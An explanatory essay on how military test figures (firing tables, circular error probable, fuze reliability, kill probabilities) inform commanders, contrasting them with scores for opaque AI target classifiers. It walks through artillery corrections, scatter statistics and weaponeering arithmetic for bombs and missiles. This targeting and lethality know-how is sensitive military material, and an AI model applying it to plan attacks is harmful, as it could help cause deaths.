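# Firing tables, kill probabilities and opaque classifiers: what commanders know about weapons from test figures

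## What a commander is told about a weapon

Armed forces test their weapons before relying on them. Test crews fire rounds over surveyed ground, plot where each one lands and count the fuzes that fail. Analysts use those records to calculate figures such as the typical miss distance or the chance that one missile destroys one tank. A commander can then use the figures to decide how many rounds to fire and how far away friendly troops have to be, without knowing how a shell works. Some weapons now also depend on software that judges what the target is. Developers test that software and report scores, but writers on military law and ethics disagree about whether commanders may rely on those scores as they have long relied on figures for shells, bombs and fuzes.

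### Who produces the figures

The United States is a well-documented case. Its Army's gunnery figures come from Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. According to the U.S. Army's *Development of firing tables for accuracy stretches back more than 100 years*, an office opened there on 6 April 1918 to prepare firing tables. Its successor was still preparing them a century later. A firing table lets a gunner work out by hand the elevation and direction of the barrel and the setting of the fuze. Dickinson (1967), in *The Production of Firing Tables for Cannon Artillery*, describes how the Army produces the tables from measured firings. Software now does most of the arithmetic. The Aberdeen office leads the NATO panel responsible for a shared ballistics program. Norway first put the program into service in 1998, and some twenty years later at least 20 nations had built it into their fire-control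 systems.

American planners get their estimates of what a weapon does to its target from the Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness, which the Pentagon chartered in 1968. DOT&E's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, an account by the Pentagon's operational test office, describes the group's manuals as the department's only source of effectiveness data for non-nuclear weapons. The manuals cover the damage a munition does, how reliably it works, how vulnerable a given target is, and how close the weapon lands to its aim point. Much of this data comes from tests on parts of targets. In fiscal year 2025, a related live-fire programme drove fragments into bundles of wiring to find out how much damage disables a component. Models then calculate a kill probability for the whole target from the component data, so a published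 figure may rest on far fewer destroyed vehicles than a reader would guess.

Little of this reaches the commander. Planning staff choose the type and number of weapons for a target, a task known as weaponeering, using software that draws on the manuals. The software gives them a kill probability, an aim point, release conditions, an estimate of collateral damage, and "risk estimate distances" for friendly troops close to the strike. DOT&E counts about 18,000 user accounts for the group's tools. Staff might recommend two bombs of a certain type to the commander, giving an 80 per cent chance of bringing down the bridge and the distance friendly troops should keep from the strike, without explaining how the fuze senses the ground.

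### What the measures mean

Precision is how tightly rounds group around their own centre. Accuracy is how close they fall to the target, so it depends on both the spread of the group and the distance of its centre from the target. A rifle that puts ten rounds through one hole a metre to the left of the bullseye is precise but inaccurate. However, Strohm (2013), in *An Introduction to the Sources of Delivery Error for Direct-Fire Ballistic Projectiles*, uses "accuracy" only for the error of the centre, and warns that researchers often use the two words interchangeably.

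Probable error measures scatter along one axis, such as range. It is the distance from the centre of the fall of shot within which a round has an even chance of landing. If the probable error in range is 20 m, half the rounds land within 20 m of the centre, short or over.

Circular error probable, or CEP, is the equivalent measure in two dimensions. It is the radius of the circle that should hold half the rounds. Here too the sources differ, this time on where to centre the circle. Webb (2012), in *Circular Probable Error for Circular and Noncircular Gaussian Impacts*, centres it on the aim point, while Strohm centres it on the average point of impact. *Examination of Circular Error Probable Approximation Techniques* allows either, and the Department of Defense's dictionary entry, *circular error probable*, doesn't specify a centre. The choice matters only if the rounds group away from the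 aim point. If a weapon consistently shoots 50 m left, a CEP measured from the centre of the group doesn't include that 50 m error.

The CEP also fixes how many rounds fall inside any other circle, provided that the errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, spread equally in both directions and centre on the aim point. Webb starts from the fact that miss distances then follow a Rayleigh distribution. With σ for the standard deviation along either axis,

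share within R = 1 − e^(−R²/2σ²)

Setting the share to one half gives CEP ≈ 1.18σ, and putting that back into the formula removes σ:

share within R = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

With a CEP of 10 m, the exponent is 1 at a radius of 10 m, and 50 per cent of rounds fall inside. At 20 m the exponent is 4 and the share is about 94 per cent; at 30 m the exponent is 9 and the share is 99.8 per cent. Only about 16 per cent of rounds land within 5 m. Many real patterns are longer than they are wide, and analysts use an approximate formula for those. Webb checked it with 100 million simulated impacts and found that the circle it gave contained slightly more than half of them.

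Half of a weapon's rounds miss by more than its circular error probable (CEP), so the figure is not a limit on how far the weapon misses. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) gives the CEP of American bombs over Germany in the Second World War as 3,300 feet. Half of them therefore exploded more than 3,300 feet from their targets, and the air force sent formations of up to 1,000 bombers to improve the odds of hitting a given target.

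The other measures concern what happens when the weapon arrives or fails to work. A single-shot kill probability is the share of single shots expected to do a defined level of damage to a defined target under stated conditions. The figure depends on all three qualifications. For example, a shot that stops a tank from moving may leave its gun working. Fuze reliability is the share of fuzes that function as designed, and the dud rate is the share of munitions that fail to explode. The two need not add up to 100 per cent, because a fuze that goes off too early has failed without leaving a dud. A danger area is the ground or airspace outside which the chance of harm from a weapon stays below a stated level. People outside it still run some risk, and somebody has to decide how much is tolerable.

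### Why the figure does not predict the next shot

A kill probability of 0.7 means that about 70 of every 100 shots fired under the stated conditions would do the defined damage. A commander can't tell from it whether the next shot will. Analysts sometimes count simulated shots instead of real ones. In Strohm's illustration, an analyst runs a trajectory model 10,000 times, with new random values for the uncertain quantities each time. If 500 of the simulated shots hit, the hit probability is 0.05.

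Any such count is an estimate, and it is less precise when the test is small. If 20 fuzes out of 20 work, the true failure rate could still be 10 per cent, because 20 fuzes from a batch that bad would all work about one time in eight. Testing more fuzes reduces this kind of uncertainty.

A test figure does not account for differences in operating conditions between the test and the war. Operating conditions are the circumstances of use that change performance, such as weather, range, viewing angle, terrain and enemy concealment. A kill probability measured by firing at a stationary tank, side-on and in clear air, may not hold for a moving tank that the crew sees head-on through smoke. Further tests, or a model that other tests support, must show that it does.

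### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Strohm sorts the causes of a miss by how long they last. A fixed bias comes with the weapon's design and affects every shot the same way. Its main source is "jump", the angle by which recoil, muzzle motion and similar disturbances throw the round off its intended line at launch. A variable bias stays constant within an engagement but changes between engagements, and usually comes from misjudging the crosswind or the range. Random error changes with every round and comes mostly from the soldier's aim and small differences in the ammunition.

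Shooters can reduce bias by zeroing the weapon, which means adjusting the sights until the group centres on the target, and by correcting for the wind as best they can judge it. If they can see where the first round lands, they can correct again. They can't correct for random error in this way, but it is the only one of the three that averages out over a salvo. Suppose a gun whose scatter has a CEP of 10 m fires 16 rounds. Half the time, the average point of impact will lie within 2.5 m of the pattern's true centre. But if a wrong range has shifted the whole pattern by 20 m, only about 7 in 100 rounds will land within 10 m of the target, compared with 50 in 100 without the shift. Firing another 16 rounds at the same setting won't change that proportion.

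Analysts combine independent sources of spread by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, as Webb does. A standard deviation of 8 m from day to day and 6 m from round to round gives 10 m in total. That total is a fair long-run figure, but it can mislead a commander, who fights on one day. On any given day the rounds group more tightly than 10 m suggests, usually around a point away from the target.

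### Hitting the wrong thing

A CEP measures distance from an aim point that someone has already chosen, so it covers delivery error but not identification error. Delivery error occurs when a weapon misses the point its user aimed at. Identification error is taking a person or object for something it is not, so that the user or the weapon aims at the wrong thing. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes fired missiles that hit the aircraft they were aimed at, but the crew had misidentified it. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, and all 290 civilians on board were killed.

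Now that guidance has cut miss distances to tens of feet or less, misidentification accounts for more of the unintended harm. Work, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, calls it the biggest cause of unintended engagements. He cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused. People made most of those mistakes, which is one reason he wants better software.

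The two errors also call for different tests. To measure delivery error, testers need a target in a known place and a way to plot the impacts. To measure identification error, they need things that are not targets, as varied and misleading as those found in war, and these are much harder to arrange on a proving ground.

### Classifiers and their scores

A classifier is software that assigns a sensor reading or a data record to a category, such as "tank" or "not a tank". Weapons have carried simple classifiers for decades. The target-recognition programs that Work describes compare sensor readings with a library of approved targets, and some weapons will not attack without a match. Developers of newer classifiers give a learning program many examples, and the program adjusts its internal weights until its answers fit them, so the developers do not write the rule themselves.

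The resulting system is often opaque: its users, and often its makers, cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque in practice if a competent person could understand it but never will, because it has too many weights and connections to work through, or because the developers retrain it before anyone can finish a review. It is opaque in principle if nobody is in a position to understand it, for instance because its layers have no meaning that a human can identify. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all systems that learn from large data sets are opaque in both ways, while small models and hand-written rules may not be. Adding a feature that explains the output does not necessarily help, since according to *AI, Trust, and Teaming*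 (2026), systems with such features are in some cases no less opaque than systems without them.

Testers can still score a classifier whose workings they cannot follow. They give it cases whose true category they know and count the right and wrong answers. Here is an invented test on 1,000 images, 200 of which show tanks:

| | Really a tank | Really something else |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier answers "tank" | 180 | 40 |
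| Classifier answers "not a tank" | 20 | 760 |

The classifier found 180 of the 200 tanks, or 90 per cent. It wrongly labelled 40 of the 800 other objects as tanks, a false positive rate of 5 per cent. It was right 940 times in 1,000, and developers call that 94 per cent its accuracy, which here does not mean how close a weapon lands to its target. A high accuracy figure can be misleading, because a program that answered "not a tank" every time would get 80 per cent. Someone about to fire wants to know how many of the "tank" answers were right, which is 180 out of 220, or 82 per cent. That percentage depends on the base rate, the share of true targets among everything the system examines (20 per cent in this test), and it falls as real tanks become rarer.

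Operating conditions matter for classifiers as they do for shells. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained on forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. If the background causes the error, the model is likely to repeat it with one vehicle after another. The error would then bias the whole engagement, and firing a larger salvo would only do more damage to the wrong targets.

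### The fuze and the classifier

Commanders needed to know how often a fuze failed, but never how it worked. They could leave it to engineers to take one apart and find out why it failed. Do commanders need to know how a classifier works?

One proposal would require anyone who authorises an attack to have sufficient information about the system's expected performance and capabilities, the target and the surroundings, and enough training to understand the system's limitations. A good test record could supply much of this information. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* holds the State responsible for judging whether the weapons it acquires are legally and ethically acceptable, so a commander can build on that earlier judgement.

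Wood and Rebera argue that a commander who limits a system to a certain area or a few hours still needs at least a minimal understanding of how it functions and what mistakes it might make, and should not deploy it without that understanding. They do not expect a commander to know what a developer knows. They worry that opacity can leave users unaware of which mistakes are possible. They imagine a system that flags an unarmed man as a threat for reasons hidden in its training. A guard who checks the video can see that he carries no weapon, but an autonomous weapon with the same software might attack him before anyone looked. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* also treats uncertainty about how a weapon functions as relevant to which uses of it are permissible.

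Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, asks how predictable and how understandable an AI weapon has to be, which are separate requirements. The fuze's test record showed that it was predictable, and its designers understood it so that the commander didn't have to. There may be nobody who understands an opaque classifier in that way, so the commander has to rely on its test record alone, even to reveal mistakes that no one thought to look for.

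## The artillery firing table

Gunners relied on test figures long before anyone tested a classifier, but their figures also drew on a good deal of physics. The firing table that the U.S. Army issued for a 105 mm howitzer in 1967 is a good example. Dickinson, who worked at the Aberdeen laboratory that produced it, describes each step from the first test rounds to the printed page.

### The test rounds

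A howitzer crew can change the range by tilting the barrel or by loading a different amount of propellant. The propellant comes in fixed amounts called charges. This howitzer has seven, and each covers a band of ranges that overlaps the next. For each charge the test crew fired 120 rounds, or 840 in all, on this programme:

| Elevation of the barrel | Rounds | What the testers varied |
|---|---|---|
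| 5° | 10 | Nothing |
| 15° | 20 | Propellant at 70°F and 125°F |
| 25° | 20 | Propellant at 70°F and 0°F |
| 35° | 20 | Propellant at 70°F and −40°F |
| 45° | 10 | Nothing |
| 55° | 20 | Shells of 32.5 lb and 33.5 lb |
| 65° | 10 | Nothing |
| Steeper than 65° | 10 | Nothing |

The standard shell weighs 33 lb and the standard propellant temperature is 70°F. When the programme included two kinds of round, the crew fired them alternately, so a slow change in the wind or the barrel would affect both kinds about equally.

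Besides recording where each shell landed, the testers measured its speed and the weather. They magnetised every shell so that it triggered two coils in front of the muzzle, and calculated its speed from the time it took to pass between them. Hourly balloon soundings recorded the wind, temperature and density of the air. Someone then plotted each round's speed against its range and investigated any that seemed inconsistent with the rest. A round was excluded from the calculations only for a legitimate reason, such as the wrong charge or weight. Without that rule, an analyst could make a howitzer look more consistent than it was by discarding outlying shots.

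### From 840 rounds to 200,000 trajectories

On their own, these results show where shells fell at eight elevations, in Maryland, in whatever weather there was. A firing table has to give an elevation for every 100 m of range, with corrections for the weather that a gunner is likely to meet. The laboratory filled the gaps with equations of motion. These treat the shell as a single point under the influence of gravity, air resistance and the rotation of the earth. Leaving out the small terms for rotation, the equations for movement along the line of fire and upwards are

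forward acceleration = −(ρVK/C) × (u − w)

upward acceleration = −(ρVK/C) × v − g

where ρ is the density of the air, V the shell's speed, u and v its forward and upward speeds, w the wind along the line of fire (positive for a tail wind) and g the acceleration due to gravity. A third equation, much like the first, covers sideways movement. K is the drag coefficient, which depends on how the shell's speed compares with the speed of sound. The laboratory usually measured it in separate firings. C is the ballistic coefficient, a measure of how well the shell keeps its speed, and the analysts worked it out from the test rounds.

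The analysts began by setting C to the shell's weight divided by the square of its diameter. A computer then used the recorded muzzle velocity and weather to calculate a trajectory for a group of ten rounds, and compared the calculated range with the group's average. If the calculated range was too short, the program raised C by a sixteenth, and it kept adjusting C until the two ranges matched. For a given charge, one value of C usually worked for every elevation up to 45 degrees. At steeper elevations, the shell tilts away from its line of flight near the top of its path, which increases drag. The equations have no term for this tilt, so the analysts lowered C along a fitted curve at those elevations.

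Much of the model was adjustment of this kind. Dickinson acknowledges that a calculated path matches the real one exactly only at its ends. The calculated flight times were too short, so the analysts fitted a correction for those as well. For drift, the sideways movement caused by the shell's spin, they tried several formulas and kept one that fitted closely and gave "a physically logical curve".

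The table for one howitzer took about 200,000 trajectories, with an average flight of 50 seconds. Fuller equations, covering all the ways a rigid body can move and turn, existed but would have needed some 10,000 hours of computer time. The simple equations needed about 20 hours. Dickinson judged them accurate enough for the purpose, though the laboratory was already preparing a better set.

Earlier ballisticians had learned that a theory can work well in one range of conditions and fail outside it. Before the First World War, armies calculated trajectories using the Italian Siacci's method. *Ballisticians in War and Peace*, the Ballistic Research Laboratories' history of the Aberdeen laboratory, describes his results as accurate for guns elevated no more than 15 degrees. During the war, guns fired barrages over the infantry and shot at aircraft. Their shells climbed high enough for the thinner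 air to affect their flight, and tables based on Siacci's method became unusable. In 1918 Major Moulton, an astronomer in civilian life, introduced a more flexible method that calculates the path in small steps. His colleagues managed to calculate 80 trajectories before the war ended.

Shells in test firings repeatedly flew further than theory predicted or fell short. A French law of air resistance, which had worked for most shells at moderate speeds, proved wrong for the new long-nosed and taper-based shells at supersonic speeds. Ballisticians needed firings to find such faults, and a theory to calculate what would happen in conditions between those they had tested.

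### Correcting for the day

The elevations in the table are right only for still air of standard temperature and density, propellant at 70°F and a shell of standard weight. A gunner has to correct for any departure from these conditions. Warmer propellant burns faster and drives the shell out at a higher speed. With the 105 mm howitzer's largest charge, propellant at −40°F lowers muzzle velocity by 13.1 m/s and propellant at 130°F raises it by 9.4 m/s. Denser air increases drag, while a tail wind reduces it because drag depends on the shell's speed through the air. Air temperature also affects drag independently of density, because it changes the speed of sound and therefore the drag coefficient.

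A heavy shell leaves the muzzle more slowly but loses less speed in flight. According to the US Army Field Artillery School's *Interior and Exterior Ballistics* (1992), a correspondence course for gunners, the lower muzzle velocity matters more on short flights, and the slower loss of speed matters more on long ones. When firing a heavy shell, the gunner therefore adds range for a short shot and subtracts it for a long one.

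Suppose the target is 10,500 m away and the crew is using the largest charge. Under standard conditions the barrel should be at 548.2 mils (a mil is a 6,400th of a full circle). Today the propellant is at 40°F, the air is 5 per cent denser than standard and there is a tail wind of 10 knots. The sample pages that Dickinson prints give these corrections:

| Condition | Correction per unit | Correction to range |
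|---|---|---|
| Cold propellant, muzzle velocity 3.4 m/s low | +18.2 m for each m/s | +62 m |
| Air 5 per cent denser | +37.0 m for each per cent | +185 m |
| Tail wind of 10 knots | −15.1 m for each knot | −151 m |
| Total | | +96 m |

The gunner then looks up the elevation for a target at about 10,600 m, which is 560.1 mils, and the shells should land around 10,500 m. If the gunner forgot to correct for the dense air, they would land about 185 m short. That is more than eleven times the probable error in range, which the same table gives as 16 m at 10,000 m.

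The table's corrections for propellant temperature and shell weight are based on test firings in which the testers deliberately varied both and measured the differences in muzzle velocity. The testers could not control the weather, so the laboratory calculated the wind corrections by computing trajectories in a 50-knot wind and dividing the change in range by 50. It treated air density in the same way, using air 10 per cent more or less dense than standard. Lebegern (1973) points out in *On the Misuse of Field Artillery Firing Tables* that the proving grounds did not fire at all when the wind rose above a set speed.

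The corrections for the earth's rotation are an even clearer case, because they could be worked out without taking a howitzer to the equator. A crew on the equator firing at a target 10,000 m away should subtract 30 m from the range when firing due east and add 30 m when firing due west.

British firing tables began to include corrections for non-standard conditions during the First World War, when gunners increasingly had to fire from the map at targets they couldn't see. British Artillery Fire Control's *Ballistics & Data* dates the change to 1915. Pre-war tables had given little more than the elevation for each range in standard conditions. From mid-1916, the tables included corrections for departures from every standard condition.

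Gunners also learned the limits of a firing table. The Field Artillery School's course describes the tables as sufficiently accurate if air density and temperature are within 10 per cent of standard, the wind along or across the line of fire is no more than 50 knots, and muzzle velocity is within 10 m/s of standard. Larger departures make the corrections less accurate. A crew using the 105 mm howitzer's largest charge at −40°F is outside these limits, because the cold propellant alone reduces muzzle velocity by 13.1 m/s. A gunner could find this out before firing by reading a thermometer, whereas a classifier's test score does not by itself show which conditions will make it unreliable.

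### The pattern of scatter

Rounds still scatter after the gunner has made every correction. The table gives this scatter as a probable error in range. If the errors follow the normal distribution, that one figure determines the whole pattern. Gunners divide the ground on each side of the centre into four strips, each one probable error deep. From the centre outwards, the strips on each side receive 25, 16, 7 and 2 per cent of the rounds. These percentages are rounded to add up to 100, but about 7 rounds in 1,000 fall outside all eight strips.

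With a probable error of 16 m, the strips together would cover 128 m. About 82 of every 100 rounds would land within 32 m of the centre. The table's "fork" column gives the change in elevation that shifts the centre by four probable errors, or half the depth of the pattern.

Even the figure for scatter is partly physics. The laboratory built it from three sources of variation between rounds:

(range error)² = (velocity error × a)² + (angle error × b)² + (C error × c)²

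All the errors are probable errors. The multipliers a, b and c, derived from the equations of motion, are the changes in range for a one-unit change in muzzle velocity, launch angle and ballistic coefficient. The velocity error comes from measurements by coils at the muzzle. The analysts inferred the other two errors, which nobody measured directly, by choosing the values that best reproduced the scatter on the ground. When the calculation gave a negative value for a squared error, which is impossible, they used a method that forced it to be positive.

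They also calculated the probable error of each ten-round group in two ways and preferred the smaller result. One method compares each round only with the next, so it largely leaves out any slow shift during the firing. Leaving out such a shift can be justified, but always taking the smaller of two estimates tends to make the gun seem more precise than it is.

### Did gunners have only statistics?

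A gunner who used a firing table relied on theory as well as the weapon's test record. A bare record of 840 shots contains no entry for a strong head wind or for thin mountain air. The table's makers used theory to decide which conditions to measure and to calculate corrections for weather that never occurred during the tests.

The analysts altered the coefficient C until the computed ranges matched the test ranges, so their method was partly curve-fitting. But they did not fit the effects of a tail wind or the earth's rotation to those ranges. These effects follow from the equations, and later firings could have shown them to be wrong, as firings had done for the French law of air resistance.

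Gunners also know some of the physics. The U.S. Army's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Field Artillery Manual Cannon Gunnery* (1996) says a basic understanding of ballistics is necessary to understand what affects precision and accuracy. The Field Artillery School's course covers how propellant burns and why a spinning shell drifts, and students need 70 per cent in the examination to pass. Much of this knowledge becomes habit at the gun. Crews ram every shell hard so that it seats the same way each time, keep ammunition out of the sun, and take the propellant's temperature every half hour to an hour. A gunner who knows that warm propellant burns faster can predict that rounds from a stack left in the sun will land long, even if nobody has tested that stack.

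Physics could not predict some other effects, so for these gunners relied on measurements alone and took new ones for each gun and lot of propellant. The course describes "tube memory", in which a barrel that has just fired a strong charge sends the next, weaker one out slightly too fast, and adds that nobody fully understands the effect. The first few rounds of a series often show a trend in muzzle velocity that gunners can't predict. New barrels of the same model may differ by 4 m/s with identical ammunition, which for the 105 mm howitzer's largest charge would change the range by about 73 m at 10,500 m. The only way to learn how fast a particular lot of propellant will drive the shell is to fire some of it.

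The description suits a commander better, who could leave the physics to the people who computed the table and served the gun.

### Taking scatter for accuracy

Knowing the physics did not stop people from misreading the table. Lebegern, who worked at the same laboratory as Dickinson, thought users misunderstood the probable error more than any other figure, because nearly all of them felt it was the one they understood. The probable error measures only precision, for one gun on one occasion, and it comes from tests in which the crews were not trying to hit a target. Users would look it up and quote it as the gun's accuracy.

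They also worked in very favourable conditions. Professional gunners fired the guns, and colleagues double-checked their preparations. They weighed every shell, held the propellant at a constant temperature, and set the barrel with instruments more precise than the sights on the gun carriage. An ordinary artillery unit has none of these advantages, so the scatter from its own exercises may differ from the printed figure. Some users who noticed the difference began to doubt their tables. Lebegern adds that the printed probable errors come from a smooth formula fitted to very uneven data, and often lie well away from the individual test results.

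The larger problem is that the centre of the rounds seldom falls on the target. Lebegern illustrates this with a 155 mm howitzer whose crew corrects its fire on the reports of an observer. All his figures are probable errors in range:

| Range | Precision (scatter around the centre) | Error of the centre | Accuracy (both combined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 10 m | 43 m | 44 m |
| 6,000 m | 19 m | 47 m | 51 m |
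| 10,000 m | 29 m | 51 m | 59 m |
| 14,000 m | 42 m | 57 m | 71 m |

The last column combines the previous two as independent errors, so at 6,000 m it is √(19² + 47²) ≈ 51. Precision gets much worse with range, while the error of the centre grows slowly. Mistaking the printed figure for accuracy therefore causes the largest proportional error at short range. The true figure is more than four times the printed one at 2,000 m and about 1.7 times at 14,000 m.

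Lebegern refers to published formulae for the error of the centre but doesn't reproduce them, and he doesn't report how many missions, if any, the 47 m figure is based on. The column is best read as an estimate for one gun, one charge and one way of adjusting fire.

The confusion affected soldiers in training. To pass the Army's artillery tests, a unit had to place the rounds from several missions in a box eight probable errors long and eight wide. The testers sized the box from the printed precision figures, so at 6,000 m it was 8 × 19 = 152 m long. If they had used accuracy, it would have been 8 × 51 = 408 m long. Lebegern offers this as the reason some units failed.

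A unit that trusted the printed figure would expect 99.3 per cent of its rounds to land within the length of the short box. But the box extends only 76 m either side of the target, about one and a half times the true probable error of 51 m, so over many missions only about 68.5 per cent of rounds would land within that length. Some rounds would also miss to the left or right.

That 68.5 per cent is an average over accurate and inaccurate missions. If the centre of the rounds falls exactly on the target, 99.3 per cent land within the 152 m length of the box. If it falls 47 m beyond the target, about 85 per cent do. In nearly one mission in five the centre is more than 94 m off, and no more than about 26 per cent of the rounds land within that length. The scatter looks just as tight wherever the centre falls, so a crew can't tell from the grouping alone that it is missing.

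### Registration and observed fire

Gunners expected the table to be somewhat wrong when they fired, and had ways of checking it. In observed fire, someone who can see the target reports where each round lands. Dickinson regarded a first-round hit as largely a coincidence, and expected an observer to bring the fire onto the target by the third or fourth round.

The usual method is to bracket the target by placing one round beyond it and one short, then halving the gap. Suppose the first round lands 270 m too far. The observer can see that it is over but not exactly how far, and asks for 400 m less. The second round lands 130 m short. Adding 200 m puts the third round 70 m over, and taking off 100 m puts the fourth 30 m short. The observer then adds 50 m, half the distance between the last two rounds, and the battery fires in earnest with its rounds centred 20 m beyond the target. This example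 ignores scatter, which can make any one of these rounds misleading. Because the battery aims at the middle of the bracket, some error in the centre of its fire remains even when the observer makes no mistakes.

Observers can also catch mistakes unrelated to ballistics. The website British Artillery in World War 2 distinguishes the error in where the rounds fall from "target location error", the distance between the point the gunners aim at and the actual target. Even a perfect firing table can't correct a wrong map reference, but an observer may notice that the shells are landing in an empty field.

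Registration uses the same idea to prepare for later targets. The crew fires several rounds at a point whose position it knows, allows for the weather, and compares the centre of where they land with the table's prediction. It then applies the difference when it fires at other targets. The Army's procedure grouped the unexplained part of the difference under "velocity error", although it might have come from a worn barrel, an unusual lot of propellant, a poor weather reading or the table itself. The crew corrected for the total without knowing which of these had caused it.

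Some users instead used the same kind of firing to look for errors in the table. In what Lebegern calls the "should hit-did hit" method, they fixed the barrel, fired several rounds, corrected for the measured conditions and attributed any remaining difference to the table. He objects that a single firing can't separate the table's error from all the others. He says only the Firing Tables Branch at Aberdeen, with records of many firings over many years, could do that, and he considers the table's error one of the smallest a gunner faces. His reasoning about single firings is sound, but it means that only the people who made the table can judge it, and he gives no figure for the table's error.

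A registration also goes out of date. If the 105 mm crew registers in the morning at 10,500 m with its propellant at 40°F, and the propellant warms to 80°F by the afternoon, muzzle velocity rises by 4.6 m/s and the same settings send the shells about 83 m too far. The crew can correct for this without registering again. It can take the propellant's temperature, look up the change in the table and keep the rest of the morning's correction.

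## Kill probabilities for bombs and missiles

A firing table helps a gunner hit a target, but it doesn't show how many hits the target can survive. The planner of an air strike needs to know in advance both how to hit the target and how many hits it will take, because the crew may have no chance to watch the first bomb land and correct the next. American planners rely on the joint effectiveness manuals for this, which date from the 1960s.

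### A manual for all the services

Before then, each armed service estimated the effects of its own munitions by its own methods. Lawrence Ullyatt, one of the analysts whose recollections appear in *Historical Perspectives on Vulnerability/Lethality Analysis* (Klopcic and Reed, 1999), remembers that the services' results tended to make their munitions look good, so that nobody would question buying them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for a joint manual in 1963. By 1967 the Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness had prepared the first manuals for the Secretary of Defense to review.

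The group's formal charter followed on 10 December 1968. Thompson (2002) writes in *A Solution to the Weaponeering Puzzle*, a briefing on the group's work, that the group's original purpose was to reconcile gaps and inaccuracies in the data the services were publishing on non-nuclear air-to-surface weapons. This fits Ullyatt's blunter account. The group was to cover only weapons already in production, which Ullyatt says was partly to keep it out of the political arguments over buying new ones.

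By 2002 military commands had given the group a list of about 660 targets, including vehicles, ships, aircraft, buildings and people. Thompson says it takes about two years to go from collecting intelligence on a target to publishing a kill probability. One manual on the vulnerability of targets to air attack was more than 4,000 pages long. Some of the group's products list ready-made probabilities, while others calculate one from the details of the planned attack.

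### What counts as a kill

The calculation starts with a target and a damage criterion, which is how badly the weapon has to damage the target. For a parked aircraft, the criterion might be that it can't take off for four hours, can't take off for 24 hours, or can never be repaired. The same bomb has a different kill probability for each criterion.

Analysts at Aberdeen worked out kill criteria for trucks in the 1960s by damaging real ones. A truck that lost its ignition system stopped immediately. One that lost all its oil ran for another 10 to 15 minutes, and one that lost its coolant ran for 25 to 30. The analysts defined an A kill as a truck that stops within 5 minutes, a B kill as one that stops within 20 and a C kill as one that stops within 40. A fragment that only drains the radiator counts as a C kill, but a truck hit that way ten minutes from the front would still deliver its load.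 Richard Kinsler, who worked on the trucks, valued these definitions because anyone could see whether a truck had stopped.

Defining a kill was harder for soldiers. Doctors and experienced combat troops rated how far each kind of wound would disable a soldier in a given role. They rated losing all use of one leg as a 100 per cent disability for an attacking soldier and 50 per cent for a defending one. The analysts then averaged such ratings over many possible wounds and called the result a probability of incapacitation. William Sacco and Wayne Copes, also writing in Klopcic and Reed's collection, point out that it is really an expected percentage. A value of 0.5 could mean that half the soldiers are out of action or that all of them are half disabled, and a planner can't tell which from the number.

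### Vulnerability and weapon effects

Next, analysts calculate the vulnerable area of each component of the target by multiplying the area it presents to the weapon by the chance that a hit on it causes the required damage. The vulnerable areas of different components can usually be added together.

Here is an example with invented figures. From the side, a truck shows 1 m² of engine, and a fragment of a certain weight and speed that hits the engine has a 0.3 chance of stopping the truck in time. The engine contributes 0.3 m² of vulnerable area. The radiator shows 0.5 m² and the chance is 0.6, which adds another 0.3 m². If a warhead sends two such fragments through every square metre at that distance, it will score 1.2 disabling hits on average. If the fragments strike at random, the chance of at least one is

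1 − e^(−2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.70

At twice the distance, the fragments spread over four times the area, and the chance falls to about 26 per cent, even before allowing for the speed they have lost.

Analysts measured only a few of the component probabilities by experiment. For the rest, Kinsler's team estimated how large a hole would disable each component and where it would have to be. They ran the calculation on a computer, compared the results with what they had seen in tests, changed the analysis and ran it again. After about three rounds they agreed that the results "did not differ too badly" from full-scale tests. The comparison was a real but loose check, and the people who made the estimates also judged the results. Their method covered holes in components and largely left out other damage, such as shock and spreading cracks.

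After a controversy over tests of the Bradley fighting vehicle in the 1980s, Congress pressed the services to fire at complete, loaded vehicles. Paul Deitz, who ran the Army's vulnerability division in the 1990s, recalls that the test results differed significantly from the models' predictions. In 2002 Thompson was still telling his audience that the manuals could only be as credible as the models behind them, and that testing those models was expensive, complex and slow.

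### From miss distance to kill probability

To get a kill probability for the whole attack, planners combine these effects with the weapon's accuracy and reliability. In a simplified example, a guided bomb destroys its target if it explodes within 15 m and does nothing if it explodes farther away. It has a CEP of 10 m, centred on the target, and works 90 per cent of the time. The CEP formula gives the share of bombs that arrive close enough:

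share within 15 m = 1 − 0.5^((15/10)²) ≈ 0.79

single-shot kill probability = 0.79 × 0.90 ≈ 0.71

One bomb therefore succeeds about 71 per cent of the time. The multiplication assumes that bombs landing far from the target are no more likely to be duds than the others.

The 10 m CEP has to include every source of miss. Thompson lists errors in aiming and target location as well as the weapon's own scatter, and also allows for enemy countermeasures. If the 10 m covers only the bomb's guidance, and the target's coordinates have an independent error of the same size, the combined CEP is about 14 m and the kill probability drops to 49 per cent. A stricter damage criterion also lowers the probability. With the original 10 m CEP, it would be 45 per cent if the bomb had to explode within 10 m of the target to do the required damage.

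The sharp edge at 15 m is also an assumption. Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, calls a weapon with this all-or-nothing effect a "cookie cutter". Real damage usually tails off with distance, as it did for the truck. Suppose instead that the chance of a kill at a distance of r metres is e^(−(r/15)²), which gives 100 per cent at the centre, 37 per cent at 15 m and 2 per cent at 30 m. Against targets spread evenly over a field, this bomb would destroy as many on average as the all-or-nothing one. Against a single target, however, its kill probability with a CEP of 10 m is only 55 per cent, which is 16 points lower. The difference comes entirely from the shape of the damage curve, because the weapon's accuracy and reliability are unchanged.

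### Firing twice

A planner who finds 71 per cent too low might send two bombs. If the bombs fail independently of each other, both fail 0.29 × 0.29 ≈ 8 per cent of the time, so at least one succeeds about 92 per cent of the time.

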